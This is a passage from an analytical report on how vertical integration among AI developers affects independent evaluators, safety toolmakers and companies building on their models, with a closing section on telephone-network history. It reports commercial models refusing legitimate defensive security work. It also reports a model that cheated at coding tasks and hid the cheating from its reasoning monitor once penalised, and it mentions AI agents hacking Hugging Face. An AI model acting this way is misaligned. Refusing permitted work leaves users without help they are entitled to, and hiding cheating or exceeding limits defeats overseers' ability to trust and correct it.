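Companies with more layers of the stack don't consistently give evaluators less access. Meta, with four layers, named eight testers and gave at least one of them a model without the usual refusals, while Anthropic, with two layers, named one tester. Meta's outside tests finished before employees across the company began using the model, and OpenAI's finished afterwards. Google is a slightly better fit for the idea that integration reduces access, since it kept control of the published summary and gave testers a less open version of its model than Meta or OpenAI did.

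The number of testers is a poor measure of independence, though. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so it partly owned at least one of its eight testers. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it.

xAI has the weakest record of the five. It had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. That was before SpaceX acquired it, so the acquisition can't be the original cause. In 2026 xAI didn't answer the survey at all, and some of its blanks in the table may therefore reflect missing information.

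The transparency scores don't correspond to integration either. xAI scored 14, the same as Midjourney, which is much less integrated. But Wan and colleagues found that Amazon and Google made similar disclosures, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Integration might explain this, since Amazon and Google own four layers each and Anthropic and OpenAI own two. Anthropic and OpenAI might also be similar because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

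The best evidence that integration matters is that the two firms in the table with the fewest layers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were the ones that announced embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. If two of the seven firms were picked at random, the chance of picking those two would be 1 in 21. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the two decisions weren't independent. OpenAI made its promise soon after Anthropic's chief executive had called for embedded evaluators.

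Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from the others in ways largely unrelated to chips or clouds. They earn most of their money from AI, so doubts about their models threaten the whole company, and both have presented themselves as safety-minded since they were founded. Wan and colleagues list other influences on their scores, including whether a company sells to businesses or consumers, whether it publishes its weights, and how much effort it puts into reporting. With only seven firms, and no evidence on testing at two of the most integrated ones, nobody can separate these influences statistically.

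Following one firm over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI loosened its exclusive contract with Microsoft in April 2026 and agreed to embedded assessments in November. Between those dates, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and the public pressure that followed is a more likely reason for the agreement than looser ties to Microsoft.

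## How integrated firms affect rival safety tools

Unlike evaluators, companies that make safety tools could lose customers to a model developer. An integrated firm can include its own tool with its model, withhold information that other tools need, forbid customers to use the model's output to build competing products, or buy a rival toolmaker.

### What the tools need

Testing tools check an application before release. Promptfoo, one of the most popular, sends test questions and simulated attacks to the models listed in a settings file and scores the replies. It needs little more than an ordinary customer account, so a provider would find it hard to block Promptfoo without also blocking paying customers. However, a change in how a model returns its answers can break the tests.

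Filters work best when the customer can turn off the provider's own filter. Monitors follow what an AI agent does in use. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) says that Fiddler's monitor traces an agent's decisions, flags changes in its behaviour and keeps records for auditors. A monitor needs logs, and to prevent a harmful action, it must also be able to pause the agent first. Both filters and monitors can use reasoning text and word probabilities.

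Many toolmakers also run AI models inside their products. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), commercial models have refused so much legitimate defensive work that security firms now avoid depending on any one of them.

### Filters that come with the model

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a filter for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which by default blocks anything it rates as medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for an older version of its AI portal, every customer can adjust the threshold, but turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. A Microsoft page for the current service lists the same default thresholds.

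Under those rules, most Azure customers could add an independent filter but couldn't replace Microsoft's. Suppose Microsoft's filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and a competitor's blocks only 0.5%. Switching would cut a customer's wrongful blocks to a quarter, but running both would raise them to about 2.5% if the filters' errors are unrelated. The competitor can still market its filter as catching harmful content that Microsoft's misses, but not as a way to reduce wrongful blocks. Setting Microsoft's filter to block only high-severity content would reduce this problem.

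The restriction doesn't cover Azure's "prompt shields", which detect attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Any customer can turn them off, and many independent security firms sell this kind of protection. But for certain uses, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims only if they keep some of Azure's optional filters on. A small toolmaker might be unable to match that promise even if its software were better.

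Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service choose whether to set up its filter, Guardrails, and can also use it with outside models such as OpenAI's and Gemini. By 2025, the adjustable filters on Google's newer Gemini models were off by default. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own four layers of the stack, so integration alone doesn't explain Microsoft's stricter rule.

Microsoft is also fairly open to rival monitors. In Copilot Studio, its product for building AI agents, customers can use Microsoft's Defender software, another company's product or a monitor they build themselves. Before an agent uses a tool, such as one that sends email, it contacts the monitor, which replies "approve" or "block" through an interface Microsoft has published. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* explains how to connect a competing product. This resembles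 the right to attach other companies' equipment to the telephone network, except that Microsoft appears to have offered it voluntarily and could withdraw it.

Outside monitors might still get less data than Defender, or get it later. Someone could check by running Defender and an outside monitor on the same agent and comparing the results, but no such comparison seems to be public.

Default filters also protect people who use products from companies that would never have bought a filter. Suppose 1,000 companies build on a model and produce equal numbers of harmful replies. If 200 of them buy a separate filter that catches 95% of their harmful replies, the filters catch 19% of all harmful replies. A default filter that catches 80% for every company does far better, even if all 200 give up their separate filters. But those 200 would then catch fewer harmful replies than before, and they may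 include the hospitals and banks that most need the extra protection. This is a reason to provide a default filter but let companies replace it with a specialist one.

### Reasoning text and word probabilities

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024. Google let developers see Gemini's raw reasoning until May 2025, when it switched to summaries. Anthropic also switched to summaries that month, with its Claude 4 models, but offered the full reasoning to some customers on request.

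A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out what a monitor is meant to detect. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers compared two automated monitors on a model that cheated at coding tasks. The one with access to the model's reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, while the one with access only to its actions caught about 60%. An outside toolmaker's monitor working from summaries would presumably catch a share between the two, although nobody seems to have published a test comparing the same commercial monitor's performance on full reasoning and on summaries.

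OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. Competitive advantage is a security concern as well as a commercial one, because a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning text to copy o1's abilities.

The third reason for hiding raw reasoning from customers is that it can be wrong or offensive, so a developer that showed it would be tempted to clean it up through training. Raw reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make it look good. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. If hiding the reasoning removes the temptation, the developer's own monitors will work better.

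These reasons justify keeping the text from the general public. They are weaker reasons to withhold it from a toolmaker that has signed a confidentiality agreement, since four developers gave METR raw reasoning text in early 2026. But a toolmaker that monitors thousands of customers would handle far more of the text than METR did, so a leak would be more useful to a competitor.

Developers also restrict access to word probabilities. As of 2025, OpenAI supplied them for some models but not its reasoning models, and Anthropic's API didn't supply them. Developers have a documented security reason for caution here too. In March 2024 researchers showed they could recover part of several commercial models from information the models' APIs returned, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Toolmakers probably lose less from this restriction than from the loss of reasoning text. In the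 lie-detection tests by Goyal and colleagues, word probabilities improved the average score only slightly.

Google owns twice as many layers of the stack as OpenAI or Anthropic, yet all three have similar policies on reasoning text. Their shared interest in protecting their models seems to explain this better than integration does. Integration matters more when a developer sells its own monitor, because that monitor could use the full reasoning text while competing monitors had only summaries.

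### Terms against competing products

A filter is often a small AI model trained on thousands of labelled examples. The cheapest way to label them is to ask a large model. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 let customers use its models' output to train classifiers, which sort text into categories, but not to distribute or sell the classifiers. A bank could therefore build a filter for its own chatbot, but a company that wanted to sell the same filter to other banks would need OpenAI's permission or another source of labels. Anthropic's commercial terms have a broader ban on using its services to build a competing product.

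Toolmakers can avoid these terms by labelling examples with an open-weight model. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, expressly allows people to train other models on its output. But the labels may be slightly worse, and a toolmaker that wants to detect faults in Claude would still prefer to learn from Claude's own replies.

No developer appears to have publicly enforced such a term against a safety toolmaker. The best-known case involves a rival developer, OpenAI. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said OpenAI could still use the model for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic evidently saw a difference between testing a model and competing with it. A toolmaker does both, so it can't be sure whether the terms allow its work, and that uncertainty could put off investors even if nobody ever enforces them.

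### Buying the toolmaker

Five deals since early 2025 had quite different results for customers who used other companies' models or clouds.

| Supplier | Buyer and date | Service to rivals' customers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, training records and monitoring | CoreWeave, completed May 2025 | Continues on rival clouds |
| Scale AI, training data and evaluation | Meta, 49% stake, June 2025 | Continued, but large customers left |
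| Humanloop, evaluation | Anthropic hired the team, August 2025 | Closed to everyone |
| Neptune, training records | OpenAI, announced December 2025 | Closure to outside customers set for March 2026 |
| Promptfoo, testing | OpenAI, announced March 2026 | Continues for rival models |

The two closures are the clearest cases of outsiders losing a tool. Humanloop (2025) announced on August 13 that its platform would shut down on September 8, giving customers 26 days to move their data. Humanloop called the deal an acquisition, but *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Anthropic hired the founders and several staff without technically buying the company's assets.

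Neptune's software records what happens inside a model during training, so its customers included companies that build models. OpenAI, which had used the software for more than a year, bought Neptune for a reported price of under $400 million and planned to keep the software for its own researchers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave. It promised not to pass their data to OpenAI and published guides for moving to at least six other products. Because customers had that many substitutes, the closure probably caused most of them some delay and annoyance. OpenAI may also have gained better oversight of its own training, which was its stated purpose. Nobody seems to have studied whether Neptune's former customers now detect fewer faults in their models.

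Promptfoo, by contrast, continued to support rival providers' models after joining OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said the company had 23 people and that more than 350,000 developers had used its software. They promised to keep the software open source and to continue supporting many providers. The deal has since closed, and Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* still listed current models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in late 2026. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its Evals product, which kept tests on OpenAI's platform. It recommended Promptfoo to customers, which lets developers keep the tests with their own code and choose the provider.

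OpenAI would gain little by dropping Claude from Promptfoo. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so somebody else could restore support within days. Business customers also tend to use several AI providers at once, which *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found in a survey of business leaders. Three of the four authors have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases, but the finding fits how Promptfoo's users work. A company that runs both GPT and Claude would sooner change its testing tool than give up one of its models.

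A subtler risk is that Promptfoo will support OpenAI's products better, or sooner, than competitors' products. Promptfoo's list has eight separate entries for OpenAI's products, three for Google's and two for Anthropic's. That may reflect how many products OpenAI sells. A fair test would compare how long each company's new models waited for support before and after OpenAI bought Promptfoo. OpenAI is also building Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. In their announcement, Promptfoo's founders argued that working inside the model and its infrastructure would let customers catch weaknesses earlier. If they are right, Frontier's customers will get a better tool than people who use the open-source version with Claude.

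CoreWeave rents out AI chips and doesn't compete with model developers, so it had less reason to favour any one model. When it finished buying Weights & Biases, CoreWeave promised that customers could still choose any cloud and any model. Weights & Biases' monitoring product, Weave, remains available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and its shared service runs on Google's, according to the company's *Deployment options and security features*. CoreWeave also said the purchase would give it insight into how the industry uses AI. Other cloud companies might not want a competitor to have that information, even if the software works equally well on every cloud.

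Scale AI seems to have lost business over concerns about confidentiality after Meta bought a 49% stake in it. Scale prepared training data for several leading developers and also tested models. It said it remained independent, but Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and reportedly feared that Meta would learn about its research. OpenAI left too, though it said it had begun reducing the work months earlier. Meta's part-ownership was enough to make Scale less useful to Meta's competitors, without Meta having to refuse anyone service.

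Toolmakers can sell to buyers other than model developers. The database company ClickHouse bought the monitoring firm Langfuse in January 2026 (Orrick, *Open-source LLM Observability*, 2026), and the security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026). In November CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Fiddler for a reported $400 million and Dreadnode, one of the firms that had tested Google's model, for $95 million. These buyers have no leading model to protect from an embarrassing test result, but the security companies have platforms to sell. CrowdStrike plans to make Fiddler part of its Falcon platform, so a small monitoring company may soon have to compete with the security firms' bundles as well as the cloud companies'.

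## How model providers treat companies that build on them

Companies that build products on someone else's model also help to oversee it, mostly unintentionally. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator who runs 500 tests has about a 5% chance of seeing one. A company that builds on the model and handles 100,000 requests a day would get about ten dangerous answers daily, and some of its customers would probably complain.

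Many deployers run several models side by side. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) counts more than 20 in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, so Windsurf's makers could compare how different models handled the same kind of work. If one model gets worse, a deployer can move its customers to another. The deployer can also tell the public about faults that the model's developer has not disclosed.

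Deployers have reasons to stay quiet about a model's failures, though. Those failures embarrass the company whose name is on the product, and a company that could lose access to the model within days has the same reason as the evaluators METR described to avoid offending the developer.

### Windsurf

In April 2025 Windsurf had revenue of about $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would withdraw access to Claude.

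Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It could buy only part of what it needed through other companies, so users on free and trial plans could keep these models only by buying their own access from Anthropic. Windsurf also lowered its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, but some users still left for competing tools.

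Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Anthropic limited Windsurf's access because it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and because the company was short of computing power. But The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which are also coding tools, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. A shortage can explain why Anthropic had to turn a customer away, but the OpenAI deal better explains why it chose Windsurf.

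Anthropic had also launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, that February, which Ramzanali and Rajan see as an additional motive. Competition can't have been the main motive, because Cursor and Copilot also competed with Claude Code and kept their access.

Windsurf restored direct access for paying users within weeks, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf's default model was based on Claude. The episode probably did lasting damage to other start-ups' confidence, because Windsurf had lost its main supplier over who might buy it rather than anything it had done with the model.

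### Outside coding tools

Anthropic sells Claude to programmers by subscription, for a flat fee of up to $200 a month, or through its API, which charges for each piece of text the model reads or writes. Some users of OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, got the flat rate because OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026 and mistakenly banned some users' accounts in the process. OpenCode users could still use Claude at API prices.

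An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, said outside tools caused faults the company couldn't properly diagnose. Many programmers suspected the real reason was cost, because an agent running overnight uses far more computing power than a person typing questions. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* records that Google restricted some Gemini subscribers in February for similar use through an agent called OpenClaw. Anthropic added its own restriction to its consumer terms the same month.

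The shortage of computing power was real. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and got something closer to 80-fold, its chief executive said in May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. That month Anthropic let subscribers use outside agent tools through their subscriptions again, but gave them a separate monthly credit for those tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). If Anthropic had simply wanted to get rid of these tools, it would have had little reason to let them back in, although it may also have feared losing subscribers to OpenAI.

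A shortage doesn't fully explain the pricing. One programmer estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of text at API prices, though that figure describes a heavy user, not a typical one. If so, a rival tool that bought the same amount through the API would have to charge over $1,000 for what Anthropic included in a $200 subscription. Economists call this a margin squeeze, in which an integrated firm sets its wholesale price so high, or its retail price so low, that an equally efficient competitor can't make a profit. Anthropic could have saved computing power by capping heavy use in every tool, including its own, but it controls how fast Claude Code uses the model, which is some reason to treat outside tools differently.

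Under the three-part test of ability, incentive and effect, the case for foreclosure is fairly weak. Anthropic could raise its competitors' costs, and it had a product that would benefit. But the documented shortage gave it another good reason to act, and OpenCode's users had alternatives. Within days of the January block, OpenCode's creator said the company was working with OpenAI to let people use their OpenAI subscriptions in OpenCode.

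### Cursor

In the same week of January, staff at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding to them in Cursor. An xAI co-founder told them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. Anthropic had cut off one of Cursor's customers while continuing to supply Claude to Cursor itself.

Anthropic's ban on building competing products could apply to Cursor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that the wording covers applications as well as models, and Cursor competes directly with Claude Code. The article cites an estimate that Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for coding tools and together hold over 70% of it. Anthropic supplies both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, its two largest competitors in that market, and its terms might let it stop supplying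 them.

If SpaceX buys Cursor, as expected, Cursor and xAI will have the same owner. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that this would give the two companies an incentive to favour each other. Cursor could make Grok its default model, for instance, or xAI could give Cursor new versions of Grok before other coding tools got them.

The purchase would also make Anthropic face the same decision it faced over Windsurf, but with a much larger customer. Anthropic would have more to lose, because it rents computing power from SpaceX. Each company could seriously harm the other, which probably makes a sudden cut-off less likely than it would be for a small start-up without that leverage.

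### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta's dispute with rival chatbot companies concerns access to users, not to a model. These companies used WhatsApp's interface for connecting business systems to offer assistants inside the app, including ChatGPT and smaller products such as Spain's Luzia. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from the interface, giving existing ones until January 15, 2026. Businesses could still use AI as a minor part of another service. After the grace period, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

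Italy's competition authority was the first to order Meta to suspend the new terms, on December 24, 2025, as it announced in *A576* (2025). It had been investigating since July whether Meta gave its own assistant an unfair advantage in WhatsApp. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

The European Commission had opened its own case in December. In February it warned Meta that it might impose temporary measures, and on March 4 Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On June 9 it imposed the measures, giving Meta five working days to restore free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It had imposed such measures only once before under the current rules,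 against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Italy had closed its case on June 8 because the Commission's investigation now covered Italy too, according to *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026).

The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta challenged it at the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

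A Meta spokesperson defended the original ban by saying that chatbots strained systems not designed for them (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). After the June order, Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

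This case looks much more like foreclosure than Anthropic's limits on coding tools do. Meta was able to exclude its rivals because no other company can offer access to WhatsApp's more than two billion users. It also had a strong incentive to do so. The rival assistants had paid nothing for access, so Meta lost no access fees by banning them, and by the switching calculation it would gain if even a few of their users moved to Meta AI.

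While access was free, Meta also carried its competitors' traffic at its own expense, which makes its complaint about strain more plausible. But a fee that covered the extra cost would have addressed this. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), who heads the Commission's competition policy, said that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that Meta had given no convincing justification. She gave no figures, so her remarks don't establish how far the fee exceeded Meta's costs.

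The effect on competition is harder to establish. A temporary order requires only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious harm. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that the main investigation, into whether Meta abused a dominant position, continues separately. The ban probably mattered less to ChatGPT, which has its own popular app, than to a small assistant that gets most of its users through WhatsApp. Meta argued that its rivals didn't need WhatsApp. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this argument in the full text of its order.

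### Restricted release of a dangerous model

A developer can also withhold a model from nearly everyone because it considers the model dangerous. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. At least one independent evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, was able to test the model and published results.

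Anthropic's choice of partners fits the security reason fairly well. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but billions of people use their software, so their repairs protect many others.

Whatever Anthropic's motive was, the restriction could still affect competition among its customers. A small security firm outside the programme had to compete without the model against CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to it. Most outside researchers also couldn't check whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said.

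The case for such a restriction should weaken as partners fix the flaws they find and other developers release equally capable models. If a developer still limited access to a few large companies after that, a commercial motive would become more likely.

### How far competition protects deployers

A provider gains little by refusing to supply a company that can easily switch to another provider, and coding tools often can. Windsurf promoted Gemini, and OpenCode turned to OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its separate credits in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex, its own coding tool. Market shares have also changed quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, when Anthropic had 40% and Google had 21%.

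GitHub Copilot is perhaps the best evidence that competition restrains these companies. Microsoft owns Copilot and a large stake in OpenAI, yet it offers Claude in Copilot alongside OpenAI's models, presumably to keep programmers who prefer Claude. Anthropic wants the revenue, so it supplies Claude even though Copilot competes directly with Claude Code.

This protection has limits. Google and OpenAI also forbid customers to use their services or output to develop competing models, though their terms are narrower than Anthropic's. If all three leading providers refused to supply the same kind of application, its makers would have to use open-weight models. According to the Brookings article, Chinese models such as GLM-5 are good enough at coding to serve as substitutes and are much cheaper, but large companies' own developers rarely use them.

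Ramzanali and Rajan add that a provider may have market power for only a few months after releasing a much better model, but that this can be long enough to ruin a start-up.

### Unequal service

Outright refusals attract attention because the customer notices at once. Slower or later service is harder to detect. Besanson proposed comparing providers' own applications with their APIs, but nobody appears to have done this.

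There is some evidence of unequal treatment at other layers of the stack. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding that a cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips in order to serve its partner, a large model developer. In July 2026 the European Commission found that rival assistants had only limited access to key functions of Google's Android, and ordered Google to give them equal access. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes.

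A basic comparison of response times between a provider's own application and its API would not cost much. If response times typically vary by about two seconds, roughly 1,600 requests through each would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 seconds. Interpreting the result would be harder, because the application may add its own instructions or let the model reason for longer, and only the provider knows exactly which settings it uses.

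Researchers could use launch dates to measure how long each major coding tool waited for access to each new model after the provider's own tool had it. It would be much harder to study whether deployers hide a model's faults to protect their access, since companies that do this are unlikely to admit it.

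## What opening the telephone network showed

Regulators spent decades trying to stop telephone companies from refusing, delaying or worsening service to outsiders. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want to use the same methods on AI and propose open-access and non-discrimination rules. They also discuss structural separation, which bars the owner of a bottleneck from competing in the market that depends on it. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage is done.

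Telephone regulators first let customers attach other companies' equipment to the network. Later they made the network's owner rent out parts of it, and in Britain they separated the network from the rest of the owner's business.

### Attaching a device

In the early 1950s AT&T had a monopoly over long-distance calls in the United States and over local service for more than 80% of the country's telephones. It banned customers from attaching equipment it hadn't supplied, and cut off service to those who did. Regulators accepted its argument that outside devices could damage the network.

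The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to give the speaker some privacy. In 1955 the FCC upheld AT&T's ban on it. The cup didn't harm the network, but the FCC thought it could garble conversations. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), ruling that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that didn't harm its staff, its equipment or other users. AT&T rewrote its terms but still banned most connections to other companies' systems.

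It still banned devices such as the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. When an operator placed an ordinary handset in the device's cradle, someone on a mobile radio could talk to someone on a telephone. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole network needed complete control over it. It warned that outside suppliers would divide responsibility for faults and resist improvements that made their equipment obsolete. The FCC rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). The commission said AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and owners of outdated devices would have to adapt them or stop using them. It struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices because the ban covered harmless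 devices as well as harmful ones.

AT&T now had to show harm instead of only suggesting it. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone division, made AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage its network. The Supreme Court of California also read the decision to mean that regulators could ban a device only if they found actual or probable harm, not just possible harm.

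### AT&T's protective device

The FCC left AT&T to write the new terms. From late 1968, AT&T let customers connect other companies' equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. The FCC allowed these terms to take effect without approving them and asked for a technical review.

The review was the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970). Its panel, which included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, found that uncontrolled connections would harm the network, for example through dangerous voltages or excessively strong signals. It also found that engineers could specify these dangers clearly enough for others to guard against them. The panel concluded that either AT&T's device or a properly enforced certification programme could protect the network,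 and that neither would hold back innovation much. It left the choice to others because it depended on economics and the structure of the industry.

AT&T defended its protective device, and its chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification in 1973. A few months later Litton, a company that sold office telephone systems, decided to leave the market. Litton sued, and the evidence in the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) shows in unusual detail how a company can frustrate a right of access. For instance, two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased it from AT&T needed no protective device, while the one that bought it from the manufacturer did.

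AT&T also failed to supply enough of the devices it required. In New England, it was late with 76% of customers' requests, by an average of ten days beyond the average of 24 days it allowed itself. An executive at one of its local companies asked how AT&T could keep requiring a device it could not provide. In many cases, when a customer switched to a competitor, AT&T's installers cut the existing wiring off flush with the wall.

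A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and Litton won about $277 million after the automatic tripling of damages in antitrust cases. On appeal, the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T said it had acted in good faith and that Litton had failed because of weak products and poor management. But much of the evidence against AT&T came from its own memos. In 1968 an internal task force had described a compulsory device as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment.

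### Evidence of harm

AT&T never produced good evidence that other companies' equipment had damaged its network. A report apparently written in 1971 by one of its representatives on an FCC advisory committee said that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". A year later, another internal report recommended dropping the device. Government agencies and about 1,600 independent telephone companies were already connected to the network without it.

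State regulators, who feared that competition would raise local telephone bills, did their own study in 1973 of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment. They concluded that this equipment had made telephone service worse, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Counting faults in outside equipment is weak evidence that it is worse unless faults in the owner's equipment are counted too.

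Some outside devices could cause harm. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell a battery-powered answering machine without AT&T's device. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no damage, but the machine had a design fault that made it dangerous in certain conditions. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit, which Phonemate built into every machine.

In late 1975 the FCC adopted the certification rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer could register a model of telephone or answering machine by showing that it met published technical standards, and customers could then plug it straight into the network. Unregistered equipment still needed the protective device. The rules applied to the telephone companies' own equipment too, so the companies could not hold competitors to a standard they didn't meet themselves.

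Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the rules in court. A Fourth Circuit majority upheld the rules in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) and accused the challengers of trying to preserve the companies' "private lawmaking authority over independent manufacturers". The companies had also complained about the cost of registration. The FCC responded by simplifying the process, which saved about $250 million by the companies' own figures.

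By 1978 the FCC had extended registration to office switchboards and removed the last requirement for special protective circuits in them. That was ten years after the Carterfone decision and four years after Litton left the market.

The evidence on what happened to the network afterwards is indirect. In 2000, the FCC gave private bodies the job of writing technical standards and approving equipment (FCC, 2020). It is unlikely to have done that if certified telephones had been damaging the network. A count of faults per line before and after 1978 would be better evidence, but none seems to be public.

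### Renting out the network

In 1984 the US government split AT&T's local telephone companies from its long-distance business. The local companies, known as the Bell companies, kept their local monopolies, and AT&T became one of the outside companies that needed access to their networks.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to exchange calls with competitors' networks and to sell competitors telephone service at a wholesale discount. Under a requirement called unbundling, they also had to rent out individual parts of their networks, such as the wire between a customer's home and the local exchange.

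The Act based the rent on cost. The FCC chose to estimate what each part would cost in an efficient modern network, including a normal profit. Suppose such a network could provide a line for $10 a month, while the local company's older network costs it $14. A competitor would pay $10. The local company would lose money on each line it rented out and might lose the customer as well, so it had strong reasons to delay renting them out.

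Economists call it sabotage when a company deliberately worsens the service it must provide to competitors. Sabotage is hard to prove because a late delivery may be an honest mistake. *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* (Mini, 2001) addressed this problem by comparing companies that had the same duties but different incentives to comply.

The Bell companies wanted to sell long-distance service to their local customers, and the Act allowed this only after they opened their local networks to competitors. GTE, the largest local company outside the Bell group, could already sell long-distance service, so it had less to gain by cooperating. AT&T asked GTE and the Bell companies for access to their local networks at about the same time. Mini compared AT&T's negotiations with GTE in 23 states and with the Bell companies in 22 of them, where the same state regulator oversaw both.

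| Measure | GTE | Bell companies |
|---|---|---|
| States with an approved agreement by March 1999 | 13 of 23 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time to approval in the 12 states where both had one | 657 days | 414 days |
| Estimated time to approval, allowing for unfinished talks | 853 days | 462 days |
| States where the company sued before the regulator's final order | 17 of 23 | 3 of 22 |
| States where it offered competitors the smaller discount on residential service | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

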